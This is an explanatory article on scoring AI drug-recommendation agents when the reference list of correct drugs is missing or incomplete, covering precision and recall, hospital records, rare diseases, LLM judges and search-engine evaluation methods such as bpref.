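# Evaluating AI treatment recommendations when the list of correct drugs is missing or incomplete

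## What is being scored, and why is the answer key often missing?

A treatment agent is a program that uses a large language model to propose drugs for a particular patient. To measure how often its proposals are right, an evaluator usually collects patient cases, attaches a list of correct drugs to each, and counts how many of the agent's drugs are on the list. This works when doctors agree on the correct drugs. For a patient with a rare disease or several illnesses at once, there is often no agreed answer, and any list that does exist may omit other drugs that would have worked as well. When the agent recommends a drug that is not on the list, the evaluator cannot immediately tell whether the agent or the list is wrong.

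### What a treatment agent does

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, while an agent uses the model as part of a larger procedure. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, reviewed 557 studies of medical systems that do some or all of the following: split a task into steps, fetch outside information, call other software, and revise their work when the results come back.

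*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) presents ATHENA-R1, an agent that can call on 212 software tools. The tools use biomedical databases and US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels for approved drugs to return a drug's approved uses, interactions with other drugs and contraindications (conditions in which a patient should not take it). In one worked case, a 77-year-old man with type 2 diabetes and early kidney disease takes metformin for diabetes, an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure and a diuretic. The agent looks into the ACE inhibitor, the diuretic and some alternatives in parallel, and finds that calcium-channel blockers do not interact with metformin. A clinician then interrupts to ask whether lactic acidosis, a dangerous side effect of metformin, is a real risk at this level of kidney function. The agent runs more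 look-ups before making a recommendation, which it provides with a record of the evidence.

That recommendation can include much more than a treatment's name. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for rare diseases that returns a ranked list of treatments, each with instructions for giving it, the expected response and the safety concerns. The system also returns goals for the short, medium and long term. In hospital prescribing, the natural unit is smaller and stricter. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions made from real patient records, defines an answer as a drug together with its dose and its route into the body.

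Work on treatment lags behind work on answering medical questions. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, examined 49 studies of healthcare agents published up to mid-2025 and found that about 59% did not implement treatment planning or prescription. Fan and colleagues found that most of the evidence on medical agents in general comes from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. Nearly everything known about these agents' accuracy therefore depends on an answer key or someone's opinion.

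### Scoring against a reference list

The reference list is the set of drugs or actions that an evaluation treats as correct for a case. For example, an invented patient with heart failure has four drugs on the list: metoprolol, enalapril, furosemide and spironolactone. The agent recommends five drugs, of which three are on the list (enalapril, furosemide and spironolactone) and two are not (carvedilol and ibuprofen).

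| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed precision | matches ÷ drugs recommended | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Observed recall | matches ÷ drugs on the list | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.90/1.35 = 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | matches ÷ all different drugs on either side | 3/6 = 0.50 |

*Overview of CHIP 2025 Shared Task 2* (2025) uses these formulas. It reports on a competition in which systems picked discharge drugs for Chinese patients from 651 candidates. The organisers computed the scores for each patient, averaged them, and ranked the entrants by the mean of Jaccard and F1. For a single patient, either score determines the other, since Jaccard equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two can rank entrants differently only because they are averaged across patients.

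The table labels its scores "observed" because they count matches with the recorded prescriptions, which may differ from the appropriate drugs. True precision is the share of recommended drugs that are appropriate, and true recall is the share of appropriate drugs that the agent recommended. A drug is appropriate when its expected benefit to this patient exceeds its expected harm, judged on the information available at the time, so a patient may still do badly on an appropriate drug. Two of the recommended drugs did not match the record. Ibuprofen can make heart failure worse. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker like metoprolol, and RxEval (Chen and colleagues) uses this pair to show how comparison with a recorded prescription would penalise a reasonable choice. Precision is therefore 4/5 but observed precision is 3/5, and the recorded list does not show which of the two unmatched drugs is harmful.

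Adding carvedilol to the list only partly fixes this. The list would then hold five drugs, and an agent with perfect judgement would still miss one, because a doctor would give this patient only one beta-blocker. Scoring by the overlap between two sets doesn't account for drugs that are alternatives to each other.

An evaluator can also loosen the matching so that any drug of the right class counts, which can change the results a lot. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) reports that its medication system, SEMPA, improved on an older system by 1.5% in Jaccard overlap on exact drug names and by 57.7% in F1 on drug classes. The paper warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, and explains that exact matching penalises every clinically equivalent substitution while class matching credits it. But class matching also credits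 substitutions that are not equivalent. Heparin and enoxaparin, two anti-clotting drugs, share a class code, yet Chen and colleagues point out in RxEval that only heparin is safe in severe kidney impairment.

### Why rare and complicated cases lack a full list

An answer key can be missing in two ways. In the first, nobody has drawn up a list of correct drugs, so observed precision is undefined. In the second, a list exists (a guideline, the drugs a hospital happened to give, or the result of a panel's vote), but its listing rate, the probability that an appropriate drug appears on it, is below one. Observed precision can then be calculated and looks ordinary, which is perhaps more dangerous because the number doesn't show that the list is incomplete.

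For rare diseases, the list of correct drugs can be missing or incomplete. In the United States a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, and researchers estimate that there are 7,000 to 10,000 such diseases. In *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, Fermaglich and Miller (2023) went through the FDA's database of orphan drugs, which are rare-disease drugs that qualify for special incentives, and found approvals for 392 diseases between 1983 and 2022, or 4–6% of all rare diseases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, gives a figure of about 5% in *Rare Disease Drugs* (2024).

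That figure leaves out drugs approved before 1983 and diseases corrected by surgery, and it counts an approved drug even if it doesn't cure or slow the disease. It also depends heavily on which diseases are counted. China's National Health Commission has an official catalogue of 207 rare diseases. According to *The impact of China's drug regulatory reform on access to orphan drugs*, 115 of them had an FDA-approved drug at the end of 2025, and 98 had a drug approved in China. More than half of the diseases in the catalogue therefore had an FDA-approved drug, compared with about one in twenty of all known rare diseases. An evaluator will find an approved drug for most cases taken from a catalogue like China's, but for few cases sampled from all known rare diseases.

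Approvals are also concentrated in certain diseases. Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, accounts for 19 of the initial approvals that Fermaglich and Miller counted. With so many drugs on the market for it, a record of what one doctor chose is likely to omit several that another doctor could justify.

Sound treatment can also go beyond approved uses. Doctors often prescribe off-label, meaning for a use that the drug's label does not cover. Nijim, Korsunska and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Disease Drug Repurposing*, put the off-label share of US prescriptions at 20% to 32%, and at up to 80% in groups such as newborns. The reason for trying a drug off-label is usually that two diseases share a mechanism. Tocilizumab, for example, blocks interleukin-6, a signalling protein that is overactive in both rheumatoid arthritis and idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, a rare disorder of the lymph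 nodes. A drug for one is therefore a candidate for the other. When Nijim and colleagues surveyed American rare-disease charities, the charities reported 94 drugs in some stage of repurposing. Of the 23 that had succeeded, 5 had won FDA approval and 18 were in off-label use. A reference list made only of approved uses would leave out all 18. The bar for success was modest, since the charities themselves reported the benefit to patients and a published case series could count as evidence that the drug worked, though in rare diseases that may be the only evidence available. Chinese specialists in rare blood diseases likewise write in *Expert consensus on the off-label use in China of drugs* that labels lag behind practice and that off-label use is often unavoidable.

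Clinical guidelines mostly do not fill the gap, for reasons that Hieltjes, Gaasterland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidelines or Other Guidance Documents for Rare Diseases in the Netherlands*. A guideline takes a great deal of expert time, Dutch funding criteria favour conditions that many specialists see, and they judge it impossible to write and update a guideline for every known rare disease. For Barth syndrome, a metabolic disorder whose Dutch patients go mainly to a single expert centre, the centre's specialists settled on a care pathway instead. Sometimes guidance exists but people do not know of it. The team on the same Dutch project took up cutaneous lymphoma, a rare skin cancer, without knowing that an international group had just finished a guideline.

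Even when specialists write a guideline for a rare disease, the evidence behind it tends to be thin, because small patient populations limit what a trial can show. *The European Reference Network on Genetic Tumour Risk Syndromes (ERN GENTURIS)* explains that under GRADE, a standard method for rating medical evidence, guidelines for many rare diseases would consist almost entirely of weak recommendations. The network, which focuses on inherited cancer risk, therefore adds a structured survey of expert opinion to the literature search. Its lowest grade covers majority decisions by experts without consistent evidence. Scoring an agent against such a guideline partly measures whether it agrees with a majority of experts.

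Patients with several illnesses at once present the same difficulty, even when each illness is common and well studied. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested agents on four such cases. In one, a 76-year-old woman needs aspirin to prevent a stroke. The aspirin has given her an ulcer, and the acid-suppressing drug she takes for the ulcer weakens her bones, although she already has osteoporosis. The clinicians who wrote the case preferred to replace aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the acid suppressant. They also gave the options of keeping both drugs and accepting the risk to her bones, or stopping the acid suppressant and accepting that the ulcer may return. Choosing among these options requires judging which harm to accept, and that can't be decided from separate guidelines for stroke, ulcer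 and osteoporosis.

Doctors disagree on such judgements. Gao and colleagues asked three physicians to rate ATHENA-R1's advice from 1 to 5 on three hospital cases. For a patient with heart failure and reduced kidney function, the physicians' average ratings were 3.50, 3.38 and 3.50. For a patient with severe asthma who had just had a heart attack, they were 4.75, 4.38 and 2.17. The physicians disagreed mostly in the cases where no guideline endorsed a single treatment. The sample is very small, though this pattern is to be expected.

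An answer key with one or two entries would omit most of the appropriate treatments that RareLens recommends. Chen and colleagues report that the system averaged 8.7 appropriate treatments and 1.3 inappropriate ones per case on 452 test cases. Its plans can include rehabilitation, nutrition and follow-up as well as drugs, and many of these items belong together in one plan, so 8.7 is not the number of rival drugs.

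### Four statuses for a recommended drug

A recommended drug can be listed and appropriate, like enalapril in the heart failure example. It can also be unlisted and appropriate, like carvedilol, or unlisted and inappropriate, like ibuprofen. It is undetermined if reviewers cannot tell from the available evidence whether it is appropriate. A drug's absence from the list rules out only the first of these categories.

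Wu and colleagues sorted their agents' advice in roughly this way, giving every unlisted action to a clinician who called it correct or wrong. Wrong actions counted against precision, and correct ones earned neither credit nor penalty. The clinician, who was one of the paper's authors, could not answer "cannot say". It is hard to know how often a reviewer would want that answer. In RxEval, a physician reviewed 95 drug options that the test's makers had designed to be wrong for the patient, and called 3 of them clinically debatable. Those options had already passed an automated check for specific evidence against them in the patient's record. An agent's free recommendations for a rare disease have not been filtered this way, so a larger share of them is presumably debatable.

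Listed answers can also be wrong. In the case of the woman with the ulcer, the preferred answer was to stop the acid suppressant, but current guidelines recommend continuing it. Wu and colleagues noticed this and accepted answers that kept the drug. An evaluator who applied the list mechanically would have marked those answers wrong.

A drug can also be less than the best choice without being inappropriate. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (Chase, Most and colleagues, 2025), seven critical care pharmacists reviewed drug regimens that four language models from 2023 wrote for intensive-care patients. The reference list came from a majority vote, and reviewers gave a reason for each drug they would stop. For GPT-4, the best of the four, the median reviewer marked 19 drugs across seven cases as open to improvement, 7 as lacking an indication (a medical reason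 to give them) and 1 as an overt error. The first category included, for example, a twice-daily blood pressure pill where a once-daily one would do. Such a drug may well do the patient more good than harm, which makes it appropriate, but it counts the same as an overt error in a simple tally of rejected drugs.

The errors discussed so far are errors of commission, in which the agent recommends something inappropriate. In an error of omission, it fails to recommend something the patient needs. Another case used by Wu and colleagues illustrates both. A 70-year-old man with kidney disease and high blood pressure develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Leaving him on low-dose aspirin without recommending an anticoagulant is an error of omission. Adding a beta-blocker to the diltiazem he already takes is an error of commission, because the two drugs can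 interact badly. Precision falls with errors of commission and recall falls with errors of omission, but both measures are only as reliable as the list of correct drugs. In this study, the best-scoring models gave correct but incomplete advice, which a precision score alone would not have shown.

### The right drug in the wrong dose or order

The scoring described so far compares only drug names, but a treatment can match by name and still be dangerous. One model in the intensive-care study recommended 250 mL of very concentrated (23.4%) saline for a patient with raised pressure in the skull. Chase and colleagues note that the usual dose is 30 mL. Methotrexate, an example from RxEval, treats rheumatoid arthritis at low doses by mouth and is chemotherapy at high doses into a vein. If only the name is checked, either version would be marked correct for either patient.

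Order and timing can matter as much. In the last of the four cases in Wu and colleagues, a man needs urgent lung surgery two months after receiving a coronary stent. He takes aspirin and clopidogrel to keep the stent from clotting, and both make bleeding more likely. Under the preferred plan, he stops clopidogrel five days before the operation, starts a short-acting substitute such as tirofiban 48 hours later, stops that 4 to 6 hours before surgery, and restarts clopidogrel within a day afterwards if bleeding permits. He takes aspirin throughout. If the answer key lists only drug names, it contains aspirin, clopidogrel and tirofiban, so an agent that advised giving all three on the morning of the operation would score 1.0 on every measure in the table above.

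To catch this, the evaluator has to score each action together with its details, and then decide how much credit to give a partly correct action. Wu and colleagues count an action with inaccurate details as half an omission. That seems fair for a blood test scheduled a day late, but it would be far too lenient for the saline.

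## How complete are the medication lists used as answer keys?

Evaluators usually take their list of correct drugs from a source created for another purpose: the prescriptions in a hospital's records, the treatments in published case reports, the approved uses on drug labels, or the recommendations in a guideline. These sources all omit some appropriate drugs, for different reasons, and some also include drugs that are wrong for the patient.

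### Drugs recorded in hospital records

Much of the research on drug recommendation uses MIMIC, a family of databases of patient records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *RAREAGENTS*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) used one version, MIMIC-IV, which covers 2008 to 2022, to test RareAgents, a system in which one language-model agent acts as the attending physician and assembles a team of specialist agents. They built a rare-disease subset called MIMIC-IV-Ext-Rare by matching the hospital's diagnosis codes to two catalogues, OMIM (genetic disorders) and Orphanet (rare diseases). They kept patients with more than one admission and dropped those with incomplete information, which left 4,760 patients and 18,522 admissions.

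For each admission, the agent receives the coded diagnoses and procedures and has to choose a combination of drugs from a list of 122 medications. The answer key is the medications the hospital's doctors prescribed, an average of 11.3 per admission.

This is a weaker test of rare-disease treatment than the dataset's name suggests. The average admission has 17 diagnoses, so most of the recorded drugs presumably treat something other than the rare disease. The menu also seems to list drug classes rather than individual drugs. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses 122 entries for MIMIC-IV, and those are class codes such as N02B, for non-opioid painkillers. Such a menu can't distinguish an orphan drug from more common drugs in the same class.

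One record used as an answer key, printed by Kang and colleagues, lists ten drug classes: hormone-blocking drugs, antiepileptics, acid suppressants, opioids, non-opioid painkillers, anti-clotting drugs, laxatives, calcium, potassium and other minerals. An older recommendation system, RAREMed, suggested six classes that are not in the record, including antinausea drugs, and the paper counts all six as false positives. But opioids often cause nausea, so an antinausea drug may have been a sound suggestion. The list of prescriptions alone is not enough to determine whether it was.

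### What doctors prescribed and what they should have prescribed

A prescription record shows one choice by one team. When two drugs would have worked equally well, like metoprolol and carvedilol in the heart failure example, the record contains only one. It also includes questionable choices. In MIMIC-IV-Ext-Rare, the rate of potentially harmful interactions among the drugs that doctors prescribed is about 7.6%. These are not all mistakes, because doctors often accept an interaction knowingly and monitor the patient, but an agent that avoided every one would lose points for doing so.

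A doctor treating a patient knows the patient's allergies, laboratory results and past reactions to drugs, while the agent gets codes for the diagnoses and procedures and, in RareAgents, the patient's earlier admissions. The agent therefore cannot predict some of the recorded drugs from the information it receives. The doctor may also have ruled out a drug that looks right from the codes, for a reason the codes do not record.

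The best version of RareAgents reached a Jaccard overlap of 0.41 and an F1 of 0.56 while recommending 13.2 medications per admission. Working back from those averages, roughly seven of the 13 matched the record. The other six count against the score, whether they would have helped or harmed the patient. OpenBioLLM-8B, a smaller medical model in the same comparison, recommended 21 medications, of which about three matched. Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenBioLLM tends to recommend irrelevant medications. That is probably true of many of its recommendations, given how few matched, but the only evidence is their absence from the record.

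Models score higher on MIMIC partly because they are familiar with the hospital's habits. In the RareAgents study, removing the agents' access to a patient's earlier admissions lowered the Jaccard overlap from 0.41 to 0.32, a bigger drop than from removing the specialist team or the drug databases. RareAgents attributes this to patient history helping the model cope with the complexity of rare diseases. A simpler explanation is that doctors tend to continue what a patient was already taking, so earlier prescriptions contain much of the answer.

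Other patients' records help too. In *TreatRAG*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave language models the records of similar MIMIC-IV patients along with each case, and the F1 of BioMistral, a biomedical model, rose from 0.23 to 0.54. On the older MIMIC-III data, Kang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on the hospital's records, and it scored a Jaccard overlap of 0.49. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 without that training, scored 0.30. Logistic regression probably scored higher because it had learned which drugs this hospital gives, and how many, rather than because it is the better prescriber. GPT-5 recommended about 13 classes per admission where the doctors had prescribed about 20, so it would have missed six or so even if all its suggestions had matched.

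An evaluator can reject some unlisted answers without asking a clinician, because a drug code that does not exist is wrong for any patient. Liu and colleagues checked the models' output against the World Health Organization's drug classification and found that 73% of BioMistral's answers were not valid codes. The figure fell to 33% when the prompt included similar patients' records. This check cannot determine whether a real drug that the doctors happened not to prescribe would have been wrong, and Liu and colleagues leave involving clinicians in those cases to future work.

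Clinicians can directly measure how much a prescription record omits by judging which unlisted drugs were appropriate. All the MIMIC scores above come from matching against the record, so they cannot be used to estimate its listing rate. The two clinician reviews described earlier cannot be used for this either, because Wu and colleagues used four specially written cases and the RxEval physician saw only drugs chosen to be wrong.

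### Rarely prescribed drugs

Scores are far lower for drugs that doctors seldom prescribe. Kang and colleagues divided the 112 drug classes in their MIMIC-III data into four groups of 28, according to how often each class appears in the training records. They computed the overlap for each class by dividing the number of admissions in which the doctors prescribed it and the system recommended it by the number in which either did.

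| System | Overlap, rarest 28 classes | Overlap, most frequent 28 classes |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN (older neural network) | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5, without training on the records | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| COGNet (best earlier system on the rarest classes) | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| GenRxR (the paper's own system) | 0.13 | 0.60 |

Kang and colleagues blame a shortage of examples and most systems' failure to consider which drugs go together. To get more examples, they have GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, invent them. The model is given the records of three patients who never took a certain drug. It picks the patient for whom the drug would be most plausible and rewrites that patient's diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. The team made 30 such records for each drug class and trained a smaller model on the real and invented records together. A licensed expert who tried to tell 50 invented records from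 50 real ones was right 45% of the time, no better than guessing.

An incomplete answer key may also lower these scores. Suppose a rarely used drug would be appropriate for 40 patients, but doctors gave it to 10 and chose an alternative for the other 30. A system that recommended it to exactly those 40 would score 10/40, or 0.25, on that drug. If doctors gave a common drug to 900 of the 1,000 patients who could benefit, a system that recommended it to exactly those 1,000 would score 0.90. An incomplete key therefore lowers scores for correct recommendations most among rare drugs if doctors use those drugs less consistently, which seems likely, though the experiment did not include a test of this. This can't explain everything in the table. A score of 0.01 more probably means the system hardly ever recommended the drugs when patients needed them.

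Rare diagnoses affect some systems more than others. For patients with a diagnosis found in fewer than 200 people in the database, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.26 for BioMistral, half its overall score. BioGPT, another biomedical model, stayed at 0.34.

### Treatments in published cases

A single hospital sees few patients with any one rare disease, so researchers also use case reports, in which doctors describe an individual patient for a medical journal. RareLens, the rare-disease system that returns ranked treatments, relies heavily on these reports. Chen and colleagues searched the medical literature for every disease in Orphanet, took up to 100 reports for each, and added hospital records from MIMIC. An automated quality screen left 42,836 rare-disease cases.

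Only 2,131 of those, about 5%, had complete information on treatment. To count as complete, a case had to include the type of treatment, the specific treatment, the patient's response and the patient's final condition. Many of the others may well name a drug, but an evaluator who also wants to know whether it worked can use only the complete cases.

Even a complete report describes only what one team tried on one patient, and it need not list alternatives that would have worked equally well. It may also include treatments that failed, and an evaluator who copied every treatment into the answer key would reward an agent for recommending the failed ones. Authors and journals are also more likely to publish unusual cases, so published treatments are not a representative sample of ordinary practice.

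### Who judged the RareLens treatments

RareLens used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to score treatments, rather than relying on matching alone. Twelve language models each wrote a treatment plan for every case, using reference information about the disease. A separate ranking model then pooled and ordered the suggestions. GPT-5 served as the judge and decided whether each treatment was appropriate.

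For each suggested treatment, GPT-5 received the patient's details, reference information on treating the disease, and the treatments the doctors had given. It recorded whether the suggestion was among them, rated it for completeness, helpfulness and safety, and combined these into a yes-or-no verdict on appropriateness. A treatment missing from the case report could therefore still count as correct.

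On 452 test cases, the treatment that RareLens ranked first was appropriate 89.8% of the time by this standard. GPT-5's own plans scored 83.0%, and the other 11 models scored between 71.0% and 81.9%. GPT-5 also judged an average of 8.7 of RareLens's ten recommendations per case appropriate, or about 87%. It gave 1.8% of the recommendations a safety rating of 2 or lower out of 5, which the paper counts as high-risk. That was the lowest share of any system, but with ten recommendations per patient, it amounts to about one high-risk recommendation for every five or six patients.

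Chen and colleagues separately measured the share of each patient's recommendations that matched treatments the patient had received, but reported it only in a supplementary chart. This share can be much lower than the share GPT-5 accepts. If a case report mentions three treatments and RareLens recommends ten, at most 30% can match, even if GPT-5 accepts nine. The accepted treatments that don't match could be appropriate ones that the report omits, or bad ones that GPT-5 wrongly accepted.

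Human reviewers checked GPT-5's verdicts on a random sample of 500 cases and agreed with 86.0% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63. In the same kind of check on diagnoses, where each case has a known answer, a smaller version of GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers 97.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.95. Because the reviewers and GPT-5 disagreed on treatment about one time in seven, roughly as often as GPT-5 rejected a RareLens recommendation, the true number of inappropriate treatments per case could be well above or below 1.3.

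Another reason to read the 89.8% with care is that RareLens's ranking model was trained on verdicts that GPT-5 had produced by the same procedure, so it was trained to put first what GPT-5 would approve. The 12 models in the comparison had no such training, which may explain some of RareLens's lead over them.

Ranking also made no difference in most cases. In 324 of the 452, GPT-5 gave every candidate treatment the same verdict. The first-ranked treatment was appropriate in about 406 cases, so GPT-5 rejected every candidate in at most 46 of those 324. In the other 278 or more, it approved every candidate, so any order would have put an appropriate treatment first. Where the order did matter, it was not very stable. When the team ran the system three times, the verdict on the first-ranked treatment was the same in all three runs for only 77% of cases. At least one of the first three treatments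 was nearly always appropriate, and the three runs agreed on whether one was in 97% of cases.

### Drug labels and guidelines

An official label lists the uses that a regulator has approved, so it is a stricter key than a record of what doctors did. It mainly omits off-label uses, and most of the successfully repurposed drugs in the charity survey by Nijim and colleagues were used off-label. A company generally has to apply for a new use to be added to a label, and it has little reason to pay for trials of an old drug that competitors sell cheaply. Labels are therefore likely to be least complete for new uses of old drugs, which are often the options left to a doctor treating a rare disease.

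Labels also differ between countries. For at least 17 of the diseases in China's official catalogue, the United States had approved a drug by the end of 2025 and China had not. An agent that recommended one of those drugs could match an American list but not a Chinese one.

A guideline usually names several options, so it omits fewer alternatives than a single patient's prescriptions do, but guidelines don't cover every disease. When Chen and colleagues built the reference information for RareLens, they included only diseases for which Orphanet offers some information on treatment. This left 1,021 of the more than 7,000 diseases that Orphanet catalogues, or about one in seven. An evaluator with a case of any other disease would have to look elsewhere for an answer key.

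An answer key built from labels or guidelines can also count a drug as correct when it is wrong for the patient, because it lists drugs by disease. A guideline may reserve a drug for patients who have already tried something safer, but a plain list omits that condition. An approved drug's label may warn against giving it to someone with kidney failure. An agent that recommended either drug to the wrong patient would still match the list, so its score can be too high as well as too low.

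### How lists go out of date

Every list reflects the drugs available when someone made it. The prescriptions in MIMIC-IV go back to 2008, so some predate sacubitril–valsartan, a combination that US regulators approved in 2015. It is now generally preferred to enalapril for patients whose hearts pump weakly. Enalapril is one of the four drugs on the reference list in the earlier heart failure example. An agent that copied that list would score 1.0 on every measure. An agent that replaced enalapril with the newer drug and kept the other three would have an observed precision and an observed recall of 3/4 each, and a Jaccard overlap of 3/5, because the improvement in treatment counts as two errors, an unlisted drug and a missed one.

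Updating an outdated medication list solves the problem only if the evaluator has decided which date the list should reflect. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent gives good advice now needs a list of today's drugs, even for a patient from 2010. To compare the agent with the doctors who treated that patient, the evaluator should judge both by what was known in 2010. This is hard with a language model that learned about later drugs in training.

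## How does the score depend on what is done with unlisted drugs?

When an agent recommends a drug not on the list, the evaluator usually counts it as wrong. The evaluator could instead count it as right, leave it out of the calculation, give it partial credit, or report the range of scores the agent might deserve. This choice can greatly change an agent's score and can reverse the ranking of two agents.

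### Two agents scored five ways

Suppose an agent recommends R drugs for a patient, of which L are on the reference list and U are not. Suppose also that every listed drug is appropriate, and that a share *a* of the unlisted drugs are appropriate too. Then:

true precision = (L + *a*U) ÷ R

The evaluator can count R, L and U but does not know *a*, so true precision could be anywhere from L/R to 1. It equals L/R, the observed precision, if none of the unlisted drugs is appropriate (*a* = 0), and 1 if all of them are (*a* = 1).

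In an invented case, the reference list has four drugs. Agent A recommends eight: three from the list, four unlisted drugs that are also appropriate, and one unlisted drug that is wrong for the patient. Agent B recommends four: three from the list and one unlisted drug that would harm the patient.

| Treatment of unlisted drugs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
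| Count them as right | 8/8 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Drop them | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| Give each half credit | 5.5/8 = 0.69 | 3.5/4 = 0.875 |
| Report a range | 0.375 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| True precision | 7/8 = 0.875 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Agent A has the higher true precision, but it scores half as high as agent B when unlisted drugs count as wrong. B's score under that rule happens to be correct because its one unlisted drug is inappropriate.

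When unlisted drugs count as right, both agents get a perfect score, and B's harmful drug doesn't lower its score. Dropping unlisted drugs from the scoring gives the same result, because a reference list contains only correct drugs, so every drug that remains is correct. Dropping them is informative only if the evaluator also has a list of drugs known to be wrong for the patient.

Giving each unlisted drug half credit still puts B ahead, and no other fixed rate of credit can put A ahead. If each unlisted drug earns credit *c*, the score is (L + *c*U)/R, which equals *c* + (1 − *c*) × L/R. For any *c* below 1, an agent with a higher observed precision (L/R) therefore gets a higher score, so the ranking is the same as if unlisted drugs had counted as wrong, even after averaging over many patients. Partial credit can change a ranking by precision only if some unlisted drugs earn more than others,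 for example because they belong to the same class as a listed drug, but crediting drugs by class brings back the problems of class matching.

Even if a clinician judges each unlisted drug, the ranking can still be wrong. The rule that Wu and colleagues used would exclude A's four appropriate unlisted drugs from the calculation, so A would score 3/4, the same as B.

Precision also doesn't measure how many bad drugs a patient would be exposed to by taking everything recommended. Both agents recommended one bad drug, but A has higher precision because it recommended more good ones. If those extra drugs are alternatives to the listed ones, the patient would not take them all, so 0.875 overstates the advantage of A's longer list. An evaluator concerned with safety should therefore report the number of bad drugs per patient as well as precision.

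### What a range can establish

Reporting a range avoids guessing *a*, but ranges cannot be used to rank agents. Every range ends at 1, so any two overlap, however far apart the agents' observed precision. The lower end can still be useful, because an agent with an observed precision of 0.9 has a true precision of at least 0.9 if all the listed drugs are appropriate. If one of A's three listed drugs were wrong for this patient, A's range would be 2/8 to 7/8 instead of 3/8 to 1.

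Each unlisted drug that reviewers accept or reject narrows the range of possible precision by 1/R. Suppose reviewers accept three of A's five unlisted drugs, reject one and cannot decide about the last. A's precision is then between 6/8 and 7/8. If they also reject B's unlisted drug, B's precision is exactly 3/4. A is therefore at least as precise as B, whether or not the undecided drug is correct.

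With hundreds of patients, reviewers may be able to judge only a sample of the unlisted drugs. They would then have to estimate *a* from that sample, separately for each agent, because *a* is likely to differ between agents. In the example, *a* is 0.8 for A and 0 for B, so applying one agent's value to the other would give badly wrong scores.

### Evaluations that penalise additions

Some current evaluations fail answers that include information missing from the reference answer. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 17,223 questions about 700 FDA drug labels. A language model, GPT-5.1, grades each response against a reference answer drawn from the label. GPT-5.1 is instructed to fail a response that adds a specific clinical fact, such as a dose or a contraindication, that the reference answer does not support and that would influence clinical use. A serious new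 warning counts as incorrect "even if it sounds medically plausible".

This makes sense for questions about the contents of a label, since a warning that is not on the label is a wrong answer. But each reference answer comes from only one or two passages, and the average label has about 46 passages. A model could fail for adding a true and relevant fact from another part of the same label. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can penalise a response for being more complete than the reference answer.

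This may have affected one of their main results. Models answered about 79% of single-passage questions correctly when they received only the passage behind the reference answer, and 53% when they received the whole label. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of long documents. Part of the drop occurred because models given the whole label wrongly declined to answer about 17% of these questions. But these models also had more true facts to add, so some of the drop may come from the grading.

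A small check suggests that the grading is strict. Human annotators accepted 12 of 19 responses to single-passage questions. The automated grader accepted 8 of those 12 and none of the other 7. It may have rejected the four that the annotators accepted because they contained extra facts, or because they lacked something the annotators considered unimportant.

Developers can also build the penalty into a system's training. *CIDGMed* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a medication recommender on MIMIC records with a target of 1 for each drug in the patient's record and 0 for every other drug. For a drug outside the record, the main training penalty is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the drug. If the doctors did not prescribe an antinausea drug, the penalty is 2.3 when the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when the probability is 0.1. A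 smaller part of the training penalty pushes the model to rank every recorded drug above every unrecorded one.

A system trained this way learns not to recommend drugs that the hospital's doctors did not prescribe, including appropriate ones. Liang and colleagues then measure its accuracy against records from the same databases, using precision and Jaccard overlap, which count every recommended drug missing from the record as an error. A high score shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the drugs it left out would have been wrong.

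### Unjudged documents in search-engine evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked on the same problem for decades. They need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but modern collections have too many documents for people to read. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts that in the first test collections, a person judged every document for every query. Later researchers turned to pooling. They pool the top-ranked documents from many different search systems, have people judge only those, and treat all others as irrelevant. This works if the systems are good and varied enough to have together found most of the relevant documents.

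A document that nobody has judged can be handled in much the same ways as an unlisted drug. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three options, all with drawbacks: assuming the document is irrelevant, which is the most common choice; removing it from the ranking, which leaves a "condensed" list; or keeping an error range on the score. Condensing works better for documents than for drugs because the people who judged the pool marked some documents as irrelevant, and those documents stay on the condensed list and count against the system.

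Chris Buckley and Ellen Voorhees used such judgements in bpref, a measure they introduced in 2004 in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) includes it among the measures designed to be robust to missing judgements. If K documents are known to be relevant, then:

bpref = (1/K) × the sum of (1 − n/K) over the relevant documents that the system found

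Here n is the number of documents people judged irrelevant that rank above the relevant one, up to a maximum of K. Unjudged documents have no effect.

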